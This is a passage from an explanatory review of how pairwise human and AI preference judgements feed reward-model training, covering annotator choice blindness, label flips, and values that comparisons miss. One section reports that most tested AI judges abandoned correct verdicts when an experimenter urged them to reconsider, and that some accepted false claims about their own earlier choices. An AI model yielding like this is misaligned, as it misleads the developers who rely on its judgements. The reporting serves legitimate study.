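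Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Psychologists call this choice blindness, and first found it with photographs of faces. One participant chose a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star, was then shown one that confused Lucifer with a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

AI raters then sorted the reasons by which response they fitted, and Wu checked the results:

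| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. They can have good reasons for choosing one of two short texts and not remember exactly what it said a few seconds later, especially when the other text is no longer on the screen. Others may notice a mismatch but assume they misread something, or decide not to complain. The 69 trials where the reason fitted the original choice suggest that people often remembered what they had liked about it.

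The experiment shows that annotators are unlikely to notice when their choice is recorded wrongly, and that a fluent explanation written afterwards may not describe why they chose. The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because ordinary annotation software doesn't swap people's answers. To find out whether the choices were arbitrary, Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again. Participants agreed with the original labels on 56.1% of pairs, not much more than the 50% expected from guessing, but this is only a hint that their choices were arbitrary.

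#### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing some of the labels, either at random or depending on how close the two responses were. These reversals didn't come from the human experiment. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. For a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. Accuracy changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

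The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. Take a pair whose true score gap is 1, so that annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the better response wins

0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 64%

of recorded choices, and the gap implied by that percentage is 0.57. The better response still scores higher, so a test that checks only the order of the two scores barely registers the damage. But the smaller gap means that training moves the language model less.

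Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more harm than flipping those on the 30% with the largest. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor way to check whether labels are reliable. Having people repeat some of their judgements would be more informative.

### How the format changes the verdicts of AI judges

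AI judges can repeat a judgement under nearly identical conditions, which makes random slips easier to rule out. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with its output set to be as predictable as possible, and its ratings and comparisons still led to different verdicts 58% of the time. Much of this disagreement arose because the model's choice changed with the order of the responses in 47% of comparisons, which the study counted as ties.

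Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that neither format was better in general. They checked AI judges against human verdicts on two sets of responses, one ordinary and one with a response designed to look good while failing to follow the user's instruction:

| Judge | Ordinary, rated singly | Ordinary, compared | Deceptive, rated singly | Deceptive, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
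| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing two responses made the judges more accurate on ordinary responses but less accurate on deceptive ones, although the strongest judge's accuracy fell only slightly. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge had correctly described the weaknesses of the worse response but still chose it. Having the judge assess each response separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the deceptive set from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4's from 77.7% to 80.9%. These models are old, and newer judges may behave differently.

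In Wu's tests of fifteen more recent judges, nine almost always rejected a false claim that they had chosen the other response. This depended partly on having their earlier reasoning in view. When the first answer contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most judges also changed their verdicts when the experimenter correctly described their choice but disagreed with it and urged them to reconsider. The typical judge did so in 91% of trials.

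The wording of the question can matter at least as much as its format. Wu cites evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift human annotators' preferences. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had language models label business texts and found that small choices, such as the prompt's phrasing or the model, moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A developer who tries one prompt for ratings and one for comparisons could easily mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of format, so they would need to test several versions of each.

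## Can comparisons express standards that span many prompts, or a conflict between values?

Some standards concern what a model does on several prompts taken together. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot should treat two rival politicians, Hart and Cole, alike. It may write jokes about both or refuse to joke about either, but it shouldn't mock one and spare the other. Give matching treatment a value of 1 and mismatched treatment a value of 0:

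| | Jokes about Cole | Refuses to joke about Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes about Hart | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses to joke about Hart | 0 | 1 |

Now show this person only the prompt about Hart, with a joke and a refusal as the two responses. If the model jokes about Cole, the joke about Hart is better by 1. If the model refuses to joke about Cole, the joke about Hart is worse by 1. The screen doesn't show what happens with Cole, and the two possibilities average out to

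½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 1) = 0

The person therefore has no preference and picks each response half the time. The same happens with the prompt about Cole. A developer with a million such choices would see an even split on both prompts and might conclude that this person doesn't care how the model handles jokes about politicians.

Cross-prompt comparisons and single ratings don't solve this if the reward model still scores each response separately. The two matching combinations together contain each of the four responses once, and so do the two mismatched ones, so the matching and mismatched totals are equal. No set of scores can therefore make both matching combinations worth 1 and both mismatched ones worth 0. The scores might still lead the model to joke about both politicians, if jokes happen to score higher on both prompts, but they can't represent the person's preference for equal treatment.

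### Separable and inseparable standards

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a general theory of such cases. They start from a decision rule, which assigns an output to every possible input, as a language model assigns responses to prompts. They suppose that a person judges whole rules by several weighted priorities, such as treating like cases alike or helping whoever is worst off. When asked about one input, the person has to combine these priorities into a single judgment about two outputs.

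Flanigan and Si work out what a priority implies for one input by switching the output for that input, keeping the rest of the rule fixed, and noting the change in value. They repeat this for every possible rule. If the change is always the same, the priority is perfectly separable. For example, a safe dose of paracetamol is better than a dangerous one by the same amount however the model handles requests for limericks. If the change is positive under some rules and negative under others, the priority is inseparable. Equal treatment of Hart and Cole is an extreme case, which they call perfectly inseparable. The joke is better by some amount under half of the possible rules, and the refusal is better by the same amount under the other half.

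Under their first theorem, the Bradley-Terry model describes a person correctly if all of that person's priorities are perfectly separable and the person can always decide. One score per response is then enough, and the rule with the highest total score also has the highest weighted value. Much of what annotators look for, such as accuracy and clear writing, seems close to separable, so pairwise data may lose little information about these qualities.

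### Which standards disappear, and which come out distorted

Flanigan and Si prove that perfectly inseparable priorities have no effect on within-prompt comparisons. In one of their examples, a person cares mostly about equality and slightly about family, but their answers lead to a rule that gives everything to the family. The same thing can happen in the example of the politicians. Suppose a person gives 90% of the weight to equal treatment and 10% to a mild partisan preference for jokes about Cole and none about Hart. This preference adds half a point for each prompt where the response matches it.

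| What the model does | Equal treatment | Partisan taste | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Refuses both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Jokes only about Cole | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Jokes only about Hart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the person answers one prompt at a time, equal treatment cancels out of the comparison, so only their partisan taste affects the choice. They prefer the refusal for Hart and the joke about Cole, each by 0.05. A developer who trains on enough of these choices will get a model that jokes only about Cole. That model is worth 0.10 to the person, who cared mainly about even-handedness and could have had a model worth 0.95.

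Better statistics can't recover the missing priority. Suppose this person chooses carefully enough that the lead of 0.05 counts as a gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the preferred response wins 73% of the time. A pure partisan, whose lead is 0.5, would produce the same 73% by choosing one-tenth as carefully. Flanigan and Si prove that the weight on a perfectly inseparable priority could be anything from zero up to, but not including, 100% without changing what the data can show.

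Other inseparable standards leave some trace, but a developer who assumes separability will misread it. Take a writer who wants about 60% of a model's stories to end happily, and suppose there are two story prompts. Adding up the squared distances from the targets for happy and sad endings gives a value of

−2 (p − 0.6)²

where p is the share of happy endings. This is −0.02 if one story ends happily, −0.32 if both do, and −0.72 if neither does. On the first prompt, a happy ending gains 0.70 if the other story is sad and loses 0.30 if the other is happy, for an average gain of 0.20. The writer therefore leans towards the happy ending, and does the same on the second prompt. The choices fit a simple taste for happy endings perfectly, so the developer trains a model that always writes them. With a target of 51%, that model would be almost as bad as one that never did.

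A language model can vary its endings at random, unlike the rules Flanigan and Si study, which always give the same output. But training on these choices would produce 60% happy endings only by coincidence, because the share also depends on the weight of the drift penalty.

Inseparable standards can also combine with other standards to produce choices that no set of scores fits. Flanigan and Si note that these choices may even form cycles, so cycles have another possible cause besides the careless errors and shifting criteria discussed earlier.

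#### How far this applies to chatbots

These results are proven and hold even with unlimited data. They assume that people give no possible rule special treatment when they fill in what the screen leaves out. An annotator who knows that the model jokes about Cole can reasonably pick the joke about Hart. That choice expresses equal treatment, but it becomes outdated if the developer later changes how the model responds to the prompt about Cole.

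Flanigan and Si's main examples are simpler than chat. They include the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will hit one of two groups of people, and the allocation of scarce goods. They argue that their theorems also matter for language models because the theorems concern the information in a comparison, regardless of which kind of system learns from it. They didn't measure how many annotators hold inseparable standards or how much weight those annotators give them.

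A developer can often avoid the problem by settling the policy first. If the written instructions say that the model should joke about politicians of every party, annotators can apply them to one prompt at a time, and ordinary comparisons work well. But whoever wrote the instructions has already chosen joking about every party over refusing to joke about any. The comparisons teach the model that choice without showing whether annotators agree with it.

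Another solution is to show annotators both prompts together and ask whether they prefer two jokes or a joke and a refusal. This is still a pairwise choice, but each option represents a whole model that answers only a few prompts, as in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with three prompts. The method works better for the example of the two politicians than for a standard about thousands of stories, which annotators could judge only from a summary.

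### Conflict and indifference

Even when every standard is separable, a forced choice may not show how a person reached it. Suppose a patient asks about the odds of surviving a cancer. One response gives the bleak figure and the other gently avoids it. Honesty counts 0.40 in favour of the first, and kindness counts 0.38 in favour of the second. On another prompt, two responses differ only by a comma, which counts 0.02 in favour of one. On both prompts, one response leads by 0.02, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same nearly even split.

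Flanigan and Si distinguish these cases by adding up the reasons on each side separately. They call it indifference when the reasons on both sides add up to very little, and conflict when they add up to a lot but one side's lead is small compared with the total. With both thresholds at 0.25, the comma case counts as indifference because its total is only 0.02. The cancer responses count as conflict because their total is 0.78 and the lead is 0.02, well below a quarter of that total.

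A tie button would record indifference and conflict as the same answer, but a developer might want to treat them differently. When people are indifferent, the model can follow somebody else's taste without any loss to them. When they are torn, it might do better to ask the patient how much they want to know.

People seem to feel conflicted when they have to choose. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which each participant decided three times which of two patients should get a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, and found at least one in 18 of the interviews. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But they also counted ordinary hedges such as "probably" and "I guess", so the count may overstate how many participants were torn.

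### What people do when they may decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) compared forced and unforced choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Participants saw 15 pairs of patients described by age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. Sixty people had to choose a patient each time, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin.

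| Group | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

They then tested two common ways of handling indecision. Discarding the coin flips gives the more popular patient 89% of the remaining votes, while counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77%. Both differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the 83% in the group that had to choose. Makers of preference datasets often discard "neither is valid" answers, and Arena's usual rating method counts a tie as half a vote for each side.

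We can also roughly estimate how the undecided people would have voted if they had been forced to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the more popular patient would have received about 776 of the second group's 930 votes. That is 195 more than the 581 they received, so about 71% of the people who chose the coin flip would have voted for that patient. This supports forced choice to some extent, because many people who would rather not decide still lean one way, and a coin flip doesn't record that preference.

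However, people may decline to choose for reasons that have little to do with how close the options are. McElfresh and colleagues list several from earlier research: both options may be bad, both may be attractive, each may be better in a different way, or people may not want to "play god". An annotator who finds both responses unacceptable might press the same button as one who can't choose between honesty and kindness.

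AI annotators may use such a button less. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 similar choices and found that they rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. In forced choices, people went against the majority 17.3% of the time, whereas the models departed from their own usual answer only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. The researchers compared many different people with repeated runs of one model, so part of this gap reflects disagreement between people. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision but didn't fully reproduce the human pattern.

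### How much do forced answers cost?

Flanigan and Si studied this with simulated people. Each person chose between candidates described by five features, by weighting those features. The researchers gave a learning program the features, and it estimated the weights from the answers, selecting questions that would be most informative. They repeated this for 40 random sets of weights.

In the first experiment, the simulated people had to choose even when they were indifferent or in conflict. The program assumed that they followed the Bradley-Terry model, but they settled the hard cases in other ways:

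| How people settled hard cases | Value lost on an average decision | Value lost on the worst possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst options. On average, the learned rule chose nearly as well as one with the right weights. This is a fair point in favor of forced choice, since a developer often cares more about good responses than about knowing exactly why people like them. But the learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, the program gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs.

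The second experiment let people say they couldn't decide. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used these answers brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. The maximum possible error is 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014. A program that learned from forced choices had an error of 0.16, although its simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A program that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34.

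An answer of "I can't decide" is informative about how a person weighs two values. Suppose honesty and kindness are the only values, and one response is ahead by 0.6 on honesty while the other is ahead by 0.9 on kindness. If someone has to choose and picks the more honest response, the developer learns that honesty has more than 60% of the weight. If the person can say they are torn and does so, and the threshold for conflict is 0.25, honesty must have between 47% and 71% of the weight. Picking the honest response is also more informative when the person could have declined to choose, because it then implies a weight above 71%.

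Learning was almost the same whether people reported conflict and indifference separately or used one button for both, so the distinction matters mainly for what a developer does with the answer. When the thresholds were so high that people were undecided most of the time, the program that learned from ideal forced choices did better.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the design may overstate the benefit of the extra button. The simulated people reported indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas tired annotators might press the button to avoid thinking. The program also chose its own questions, and the button might help less when questions are chosen at random. Finally, the program was given all five features in advance, unlike a reward model reading free text.

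### Are preferences incomplete?

Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or values them equally. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that people with competing values often can't rank two options at all. They consider current AI training "flawed from the start" because it forces annotators to choose anyway.

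A small improvement to one option can show whether someone values two options equally or is unable to rank them. If an annotator values the blunt and gentle cancer responses exactly equally, making the blunt one slightly clearer should settle the choice. If the annotator is still torn, they didn't value the two equally. Benavoli and colleagues also distinguish being unable to rank two responses from cases where one is better but the annotator can't detect such a small difference.

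Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that options are never incomparable, and that there are more ways to compare things than people usually suppose. This is an objection to calling the cancer responses incomparable, but it does little to defend forced choice, because a rater with only two buttons can't record those other kinds of comparison.

The stronger defence is that a model of choices can treat indecision as noise. Benavoli and colleagues' own mathematics partly supports this. They assume that a person who has to choose weighs the two values afresh each time, with a weight that varies around a usual level t. The chance of choosing response x over response y is then about

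Φ( [t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / [τ |d₁ − d₂|] )

where d₁ and d₂ are x's leads on the two values, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is an ordinary model of noisy choice. The response that is better at the person's usual weight still wins more than half the time, so enough forced choices would reveal which one that is.

However, the amount of noise depends on the pair. Suppose t is one half and τ is 0.1. A response that leads by 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on kindness has an average lead of 0.5 and wins almost every time. A response that leads by 5 on honesty and trails by 4 on kindness has the same average lead but wins only 71% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat its lead as much smaller. The defence also requires that people's forced answers vary around the trade-off they would endorse. People who settle hard cases by favouring someone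 like themselves add a bias that more data won't remove.

Benavoli and colleagues also model an AI system that can either act or leave the decision to a person. If the system is certain what the person values but regards them as prone to error, deferring is never its best option. Forcing someone to choose between incomparable options makes them look prone to error, even if they are fully rational. If they can report that the options are incomparable, deferring may be the system's best option. A system that is uncertain what the person values may have reason to defer even without such reports.

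### Asking people for their priorities

Because comparisons can't reveal some standards, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about them directly. A developer would first have people describe in their own words how the model should and shouldn't behave. The developer would then turn each priority into a formula that scores any set of responses, and use comparisons to estimate each priority's weight. If people mentioned further priorities when explaining their choices, the developer could use these to reinterpret their earlier answers.

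Once the developer knows that someone wants only a limited share of happy endings, they don't have to take one choice of a happy ending to mean that the person wants them every time. Perfectly inseparable priorities also require another kind of question, because within-prompt comparisons can't reveal their weights even when the developer knows they exist. One question about whole models could distinguish the two people in the earlier example. If they had to choose between a model that jokes about both politicians and one that jokes only about Cole, the person who cares mostly about equal treatment would nearly always pick the first, and the pure partisan would usually pick the second.

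Flanigan and Si propose this method but haven't tested it. The hardest step may be turning words into formulas. "Treat politicians equally" could mean that the model refuses equally often, that its jokes are equally harsh, or that each politician gets the jokes their record deserves. They point out that people may not know which version they mean, and suggest that a developer keep several interpretations open and ask again when the difference would affect a decision.

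Some evidence suggests that people can report what matters to them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several attributes and then said how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also gave a fully correct description of how they chose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

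These results are encouraging for simple, separable priorities. But the participants were describing choices they had just made in controlled settings, and the experiment with swapped answers showed that people's explanations of their choices between chatbot responses can be unreliable. A person who wants Hart and Cole to be treated equally would also have to think of that standard without seeing an example of unequal treatment, because each prompt looks fine on its own. Showing people a model's responses to many related prompts before asking for their priorities might help them notice such standards.

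## Do comparisons reveal the values behind a choice?

A tenant asks whether their landlord can legally keep part of the deposit because of a stained carpet. Response A explains the rule correctly and sympathetically in three paragraphs, and agrees that the landlord is in the wrong. Response B gets the rule slightly wrong in two curt sentences and suggests that the tenant may owe the money. An annotator picks A. The developer learns that A won, but not whether the annotator chose it because it was more accurate, kinder, longer or more agreeable.

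Suppose the annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of these qualities:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × length + w₄ × agreement

Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B on each criterion. Someone who cares only about accuracy (w₁ = 1, the rest zero) prefers A by 1, and so does someone who only wants the model to take the tenant's side (w₄ = 1, the rest zero). Under the Bradley-Terry model, both pick A 73% of the time, no matter how many times they repeat the comparison.

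A different pair of responses would distinguish the person who wants accuracy from the person who wants agreement. Another tenant has burned a hole in the carpet and does owe the money. Response C says so, while response D is just as long and kind but sides with the tenant. The person who wants accuracy picks C 73% of the time, and the other person picks it 27% of the time. Choices can therefore reveal reasons if the relevant qualities vary separately and somebody measures them.

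### Recovering reasons from existing choices

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model read pairs of responses with the winner marked and propose principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They merged near-duplicates and kept the principles that best helped a model reproduce the choices. In one test, they reversed the labels on a set of human choices so that the less popular response always won. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% when given principles inferred from 65 other pairs.

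The principles clearly carry information about the choices, but Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists can fit the same data equally well, and that nobody can confirm that the annotators used any of them. One principle favours the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to nearly all the pairs in one dataset and matched the annotators' choice in 57.7% of them. Few annotators can have thought excessive length was a merit, so the principle probably reflects something else that longer responses tend to have.

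In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) converted the two responses in each comparison into lists of numbers representing their meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model named the features (one was "uses emojis"), and a regression estimated how each one changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Across seven datasets, predicting the winner from these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did.

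In one of these datasets, annotators explained some of their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature the method detected in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that were absent. This is good evidence that the features overlap with the reasons people gave, though many explanations matched none of the detected features.

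Movva and colleagues left out prompts with objectively correct answers, partly because their method's numerical representation is unlikely to show whether a response is correct. In the deposit example, the method might detect that A took the tenant's side, but probably not that it got the law right.

Pairwise data also can't show a preference about something that never differs within a pair. If every response to a question about marriage is secular, no number of choices will show whether annotators would have preferred a religious one. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those differed more in content.

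A feature can also suggest the wrong value. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to give responses about sustainability lower scores, even when the user had asked about it.

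### What people say they want

A developer could also ask people what they value. PRISM includes both such statements and ratings from the same people, so the two can be compared. In late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in two to five sentences how an AI model should behave, and most of them then talked to several models and rated the responses.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the descriptions by the values they mentioned. One researcher coded all of them and another independently coded a tenth, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49). Truthfulness was the most common value, requested by 49% of respondents, followed by friendliness and care at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and protection from harm at 21%. Respondents gave the wishes that came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention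 politeness may still have wanted it.

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an issue so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted views that might be unpopular or offensive. Other wishes conflicted directly. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship.

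The survey had invited people to describe how the model should adapt to different contexts, and many of their wishes came with conditions. One respondent wanted no aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another said the model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons can't capture such conditions.

A single choice does not reveal the values behind it. An annotator who picks a clean story over one full of swearing may want no swearing at all, or none unless the user asks for it. A second comparison, on a prompt where the user requests a foul-mouthed pirate, would show which the annotator wants, as the teenagers' prompt did for the two explanations of armed robbery. Exceptions that few users ask for are the most likely to be missing from the data.

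### Do people's verdicts match their stated values?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that people who ask for truth may unknowingly reward falsehood, but their direct evidence is thin. They checked 50 random PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, made a much larger comparison with the same dataset, covering 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then scored up to four responses to each opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. These scores are ratings rather than forced choices, but comparing them within a conversation shows which responses a person favoured.

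Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest link with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues used a measurable feature of the text to represent each quality the survey did ask about, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. At first, stated priorities seemed to make almost no difference. People who gave a quality more importance did not reliably give more weight to its feature, and the average effect was 0.09 points, which could easily be zero.

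But most of these features were poor measures. Responses with more numbers and names, for example, hardly seemed more factual to the people who read them. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each quality by how well other participants thought each model performed on it. With this measure, people who gave a quality more importance did favour the models that others considered strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities, the average effect fell to about zero.

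Much of the apparent gap between what people said they valued and how they judged responses may therefore have come from how the researchers measured the qualities. The link was still weak compared with the 52-point range of scores in a typical conversation. The new measure also reflects a model's general reputation rather than the accuracy of a particular response.

### Mistaken choices or idealised statements?

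Where a gap remains, people's choices may not serve their values. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer responses as more factual. Someone who wants accuracy but can't check it may use length as a clue, so choosing the longer response can be a way of seeking accuracy. Length may even have been a reasonable clue here, since the median response had only 57 words and a longer one could often say more. On this reading, a user who picks a response without noticing its error still values truth.

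The statements may also be idealised. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of language models' own preferences, notes the long-standing view in economics that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. People can easily ask for truth in a survey, but choosing a truthful response may mean accepting an unwelcome answer. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda.

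A developer could tell these cases apart by pointing out the error and asking again. Someone who then switches had made a mistake by their own standard, while someone who accepts the correction but keeps their choice cares less about accuracy than they said. The vaccine sceptic would probably reject the correction, so they fit neither description.

In an experiment with simpler options, people's past choices predicted their later choices better than their written instructions did. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. The model predicted 74% of each person's later choices from the earlier choices, and 71% from the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as well as it did from the instructions. Much of the difference arose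 because people found the instructions hard to write, since instructions written by an AI model worked about as well as the full set of choices.

However, the researchers scored both methods by how well they predicted further choices. That suits the lotteries, where the aim was to predict what the person would pick. If someone's choices between chatbot responses fall short of their values, a method that predicts those choices perfectly will reproduce the failure. Lotteries also differ in a few visible numbers, so people can compare them without guessing whether one is accurate.

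Specific statements of preference may predict people's choices better than general ones. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Their ranking of qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

### Liking a response and judging that it meets a norm

An annotator may enjoy a crude joke from a technical-support chatbot and still think it inappropriate. They may pick the joke when asked which response they prefer, but reject it when asked which is appropriate for technical support. These answers are consistent because liking a response is different from judging that it meets a norm.

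*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats appropriateness as social guidance that prescribes some conduct and rules out other conduct. In this account, a norm exists where a community conventionally approves or disapproves of a behaviour, and the pattern extends to strangers. What counts as appropriate depends on the setting, can be arbitrary and changes over time. On this view, one annotator's taste is weak evidence of a norm, and annotators can't judge appropriateness without knowing the setting.

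The theory also gives a reason to use comparisons. Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms that people can state as rules from implicit norms, such as how close to stand during a conversation. People can tell when someone stands too close, even though they can't give a precise rule. An annotator may likewise see that a message of condolence is too breezy without being able to say where the limit is. Examples can teach a model such norms where a written policy can't, as long as annotators are asked about the norm.

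*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that current training confuses "norm-specific judgments with all-things-considered preferences". Annotators apply one standard when they judge which response is more harmful, but when they say which they prefer, they may also weigh its humour, its length and whether it agrees with them. A developer who trains one reward model on both kinds of answer treats them as measuring the same thing.

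Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points on Arena, often when the rival response contained unsafe material. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. The two datasets had different people and prompts, but they also differed in what people were asked to judge. Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests, while some of Anthropic's annotators were asked to identify the more harmful response. A vote against a refusal shows what that user wanted at the time, but the user might still think a public chatbot should refuse.

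Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal had lost most clearly. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% of the questions right on a safety test, up from 8.9%, and did no worse on other tests. Guessing would give 25% on the safety test. The researchers used the votes to find these pairs, but they relied on a norm from outside the votes to decide that the voters were wrong.

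Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet standards that suit their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant. The people affected would agree on these standards. Reaching agreement remains hard, but developers could still use pairwise data, because once a standard exists, they can ask annotators which of two responses meets it better. The objection is therefore mainly to the question that annotators answer.

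### Values as structured reasons

Even an answer about a norm doesn't explain why the norm matters. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a person who puts career before relationships makes the same choice whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. A ranking can't record the belief that honesty matters because it makes trust possible, or that someone looks after their health to be there for their children. Such reasons help in new situations. If honesty matters because of trust, a model has grounds to avoid a statement that is literally true but misleading, even if nobody has compared such responses.

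They want developers to record values together with these connections, and they don't think plain text is enough. The instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. People also tend to write slogans in free text. In one project they describe, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. An AI interviewer asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. This drew out considerations that people on both sides might share, whereas a direct question might have produced answers like "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

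Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical". It also relies on people's stated reasons, which the experiment with swapped answers showed can be unreliable. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for choosing a response closely tracked how well they thought it performed on the quality in question (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely tracked the measured features of the text (about 0.03). People could apparently report their impressions of a response, but not which features had produced them. Part of the stronger association may also arise because people answered both questions together after the conversation.

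That may be enough for some purposes. If annotators say they chose a response because it seemed accurate, the developer learns that they wanted accuracy and can have an expert check whether the response is accurate.

### Preferences without a theory of value

People can agree on a choice without agreeing on the reasons for it, which gives choices an advantage over all these alternatives. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both prefer the response that doesn't lie, and a developer can use their choices without resolving their disagreement. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a critical review by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), quotes a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues that describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. Choices are also quick to make and easy to collect in large numbers, whereas interviews about values take time and need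 interpretation.

Edelman and colleagues reply that the method isn't neutral, because someone has to select the comparisons. To find out whether a person values integrity, a developer has to show them cases where honesty conflicts with kindness, or where keeping a promise requires a sacrifice. Selecting those cases already requires some idea of what integrity is. The contrast between PRISM and Community Alignment supports this, since different ways of generating responses let people express different preferences.

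A weaker form of the defence still holds. Developers need some view of which values might matter to choose good pairs, but they don't need a full theory of those values, and annotators don't have to agree on one. Developers can also add new kinds of pairs when they find they have missed something.

### Whose choices are they?

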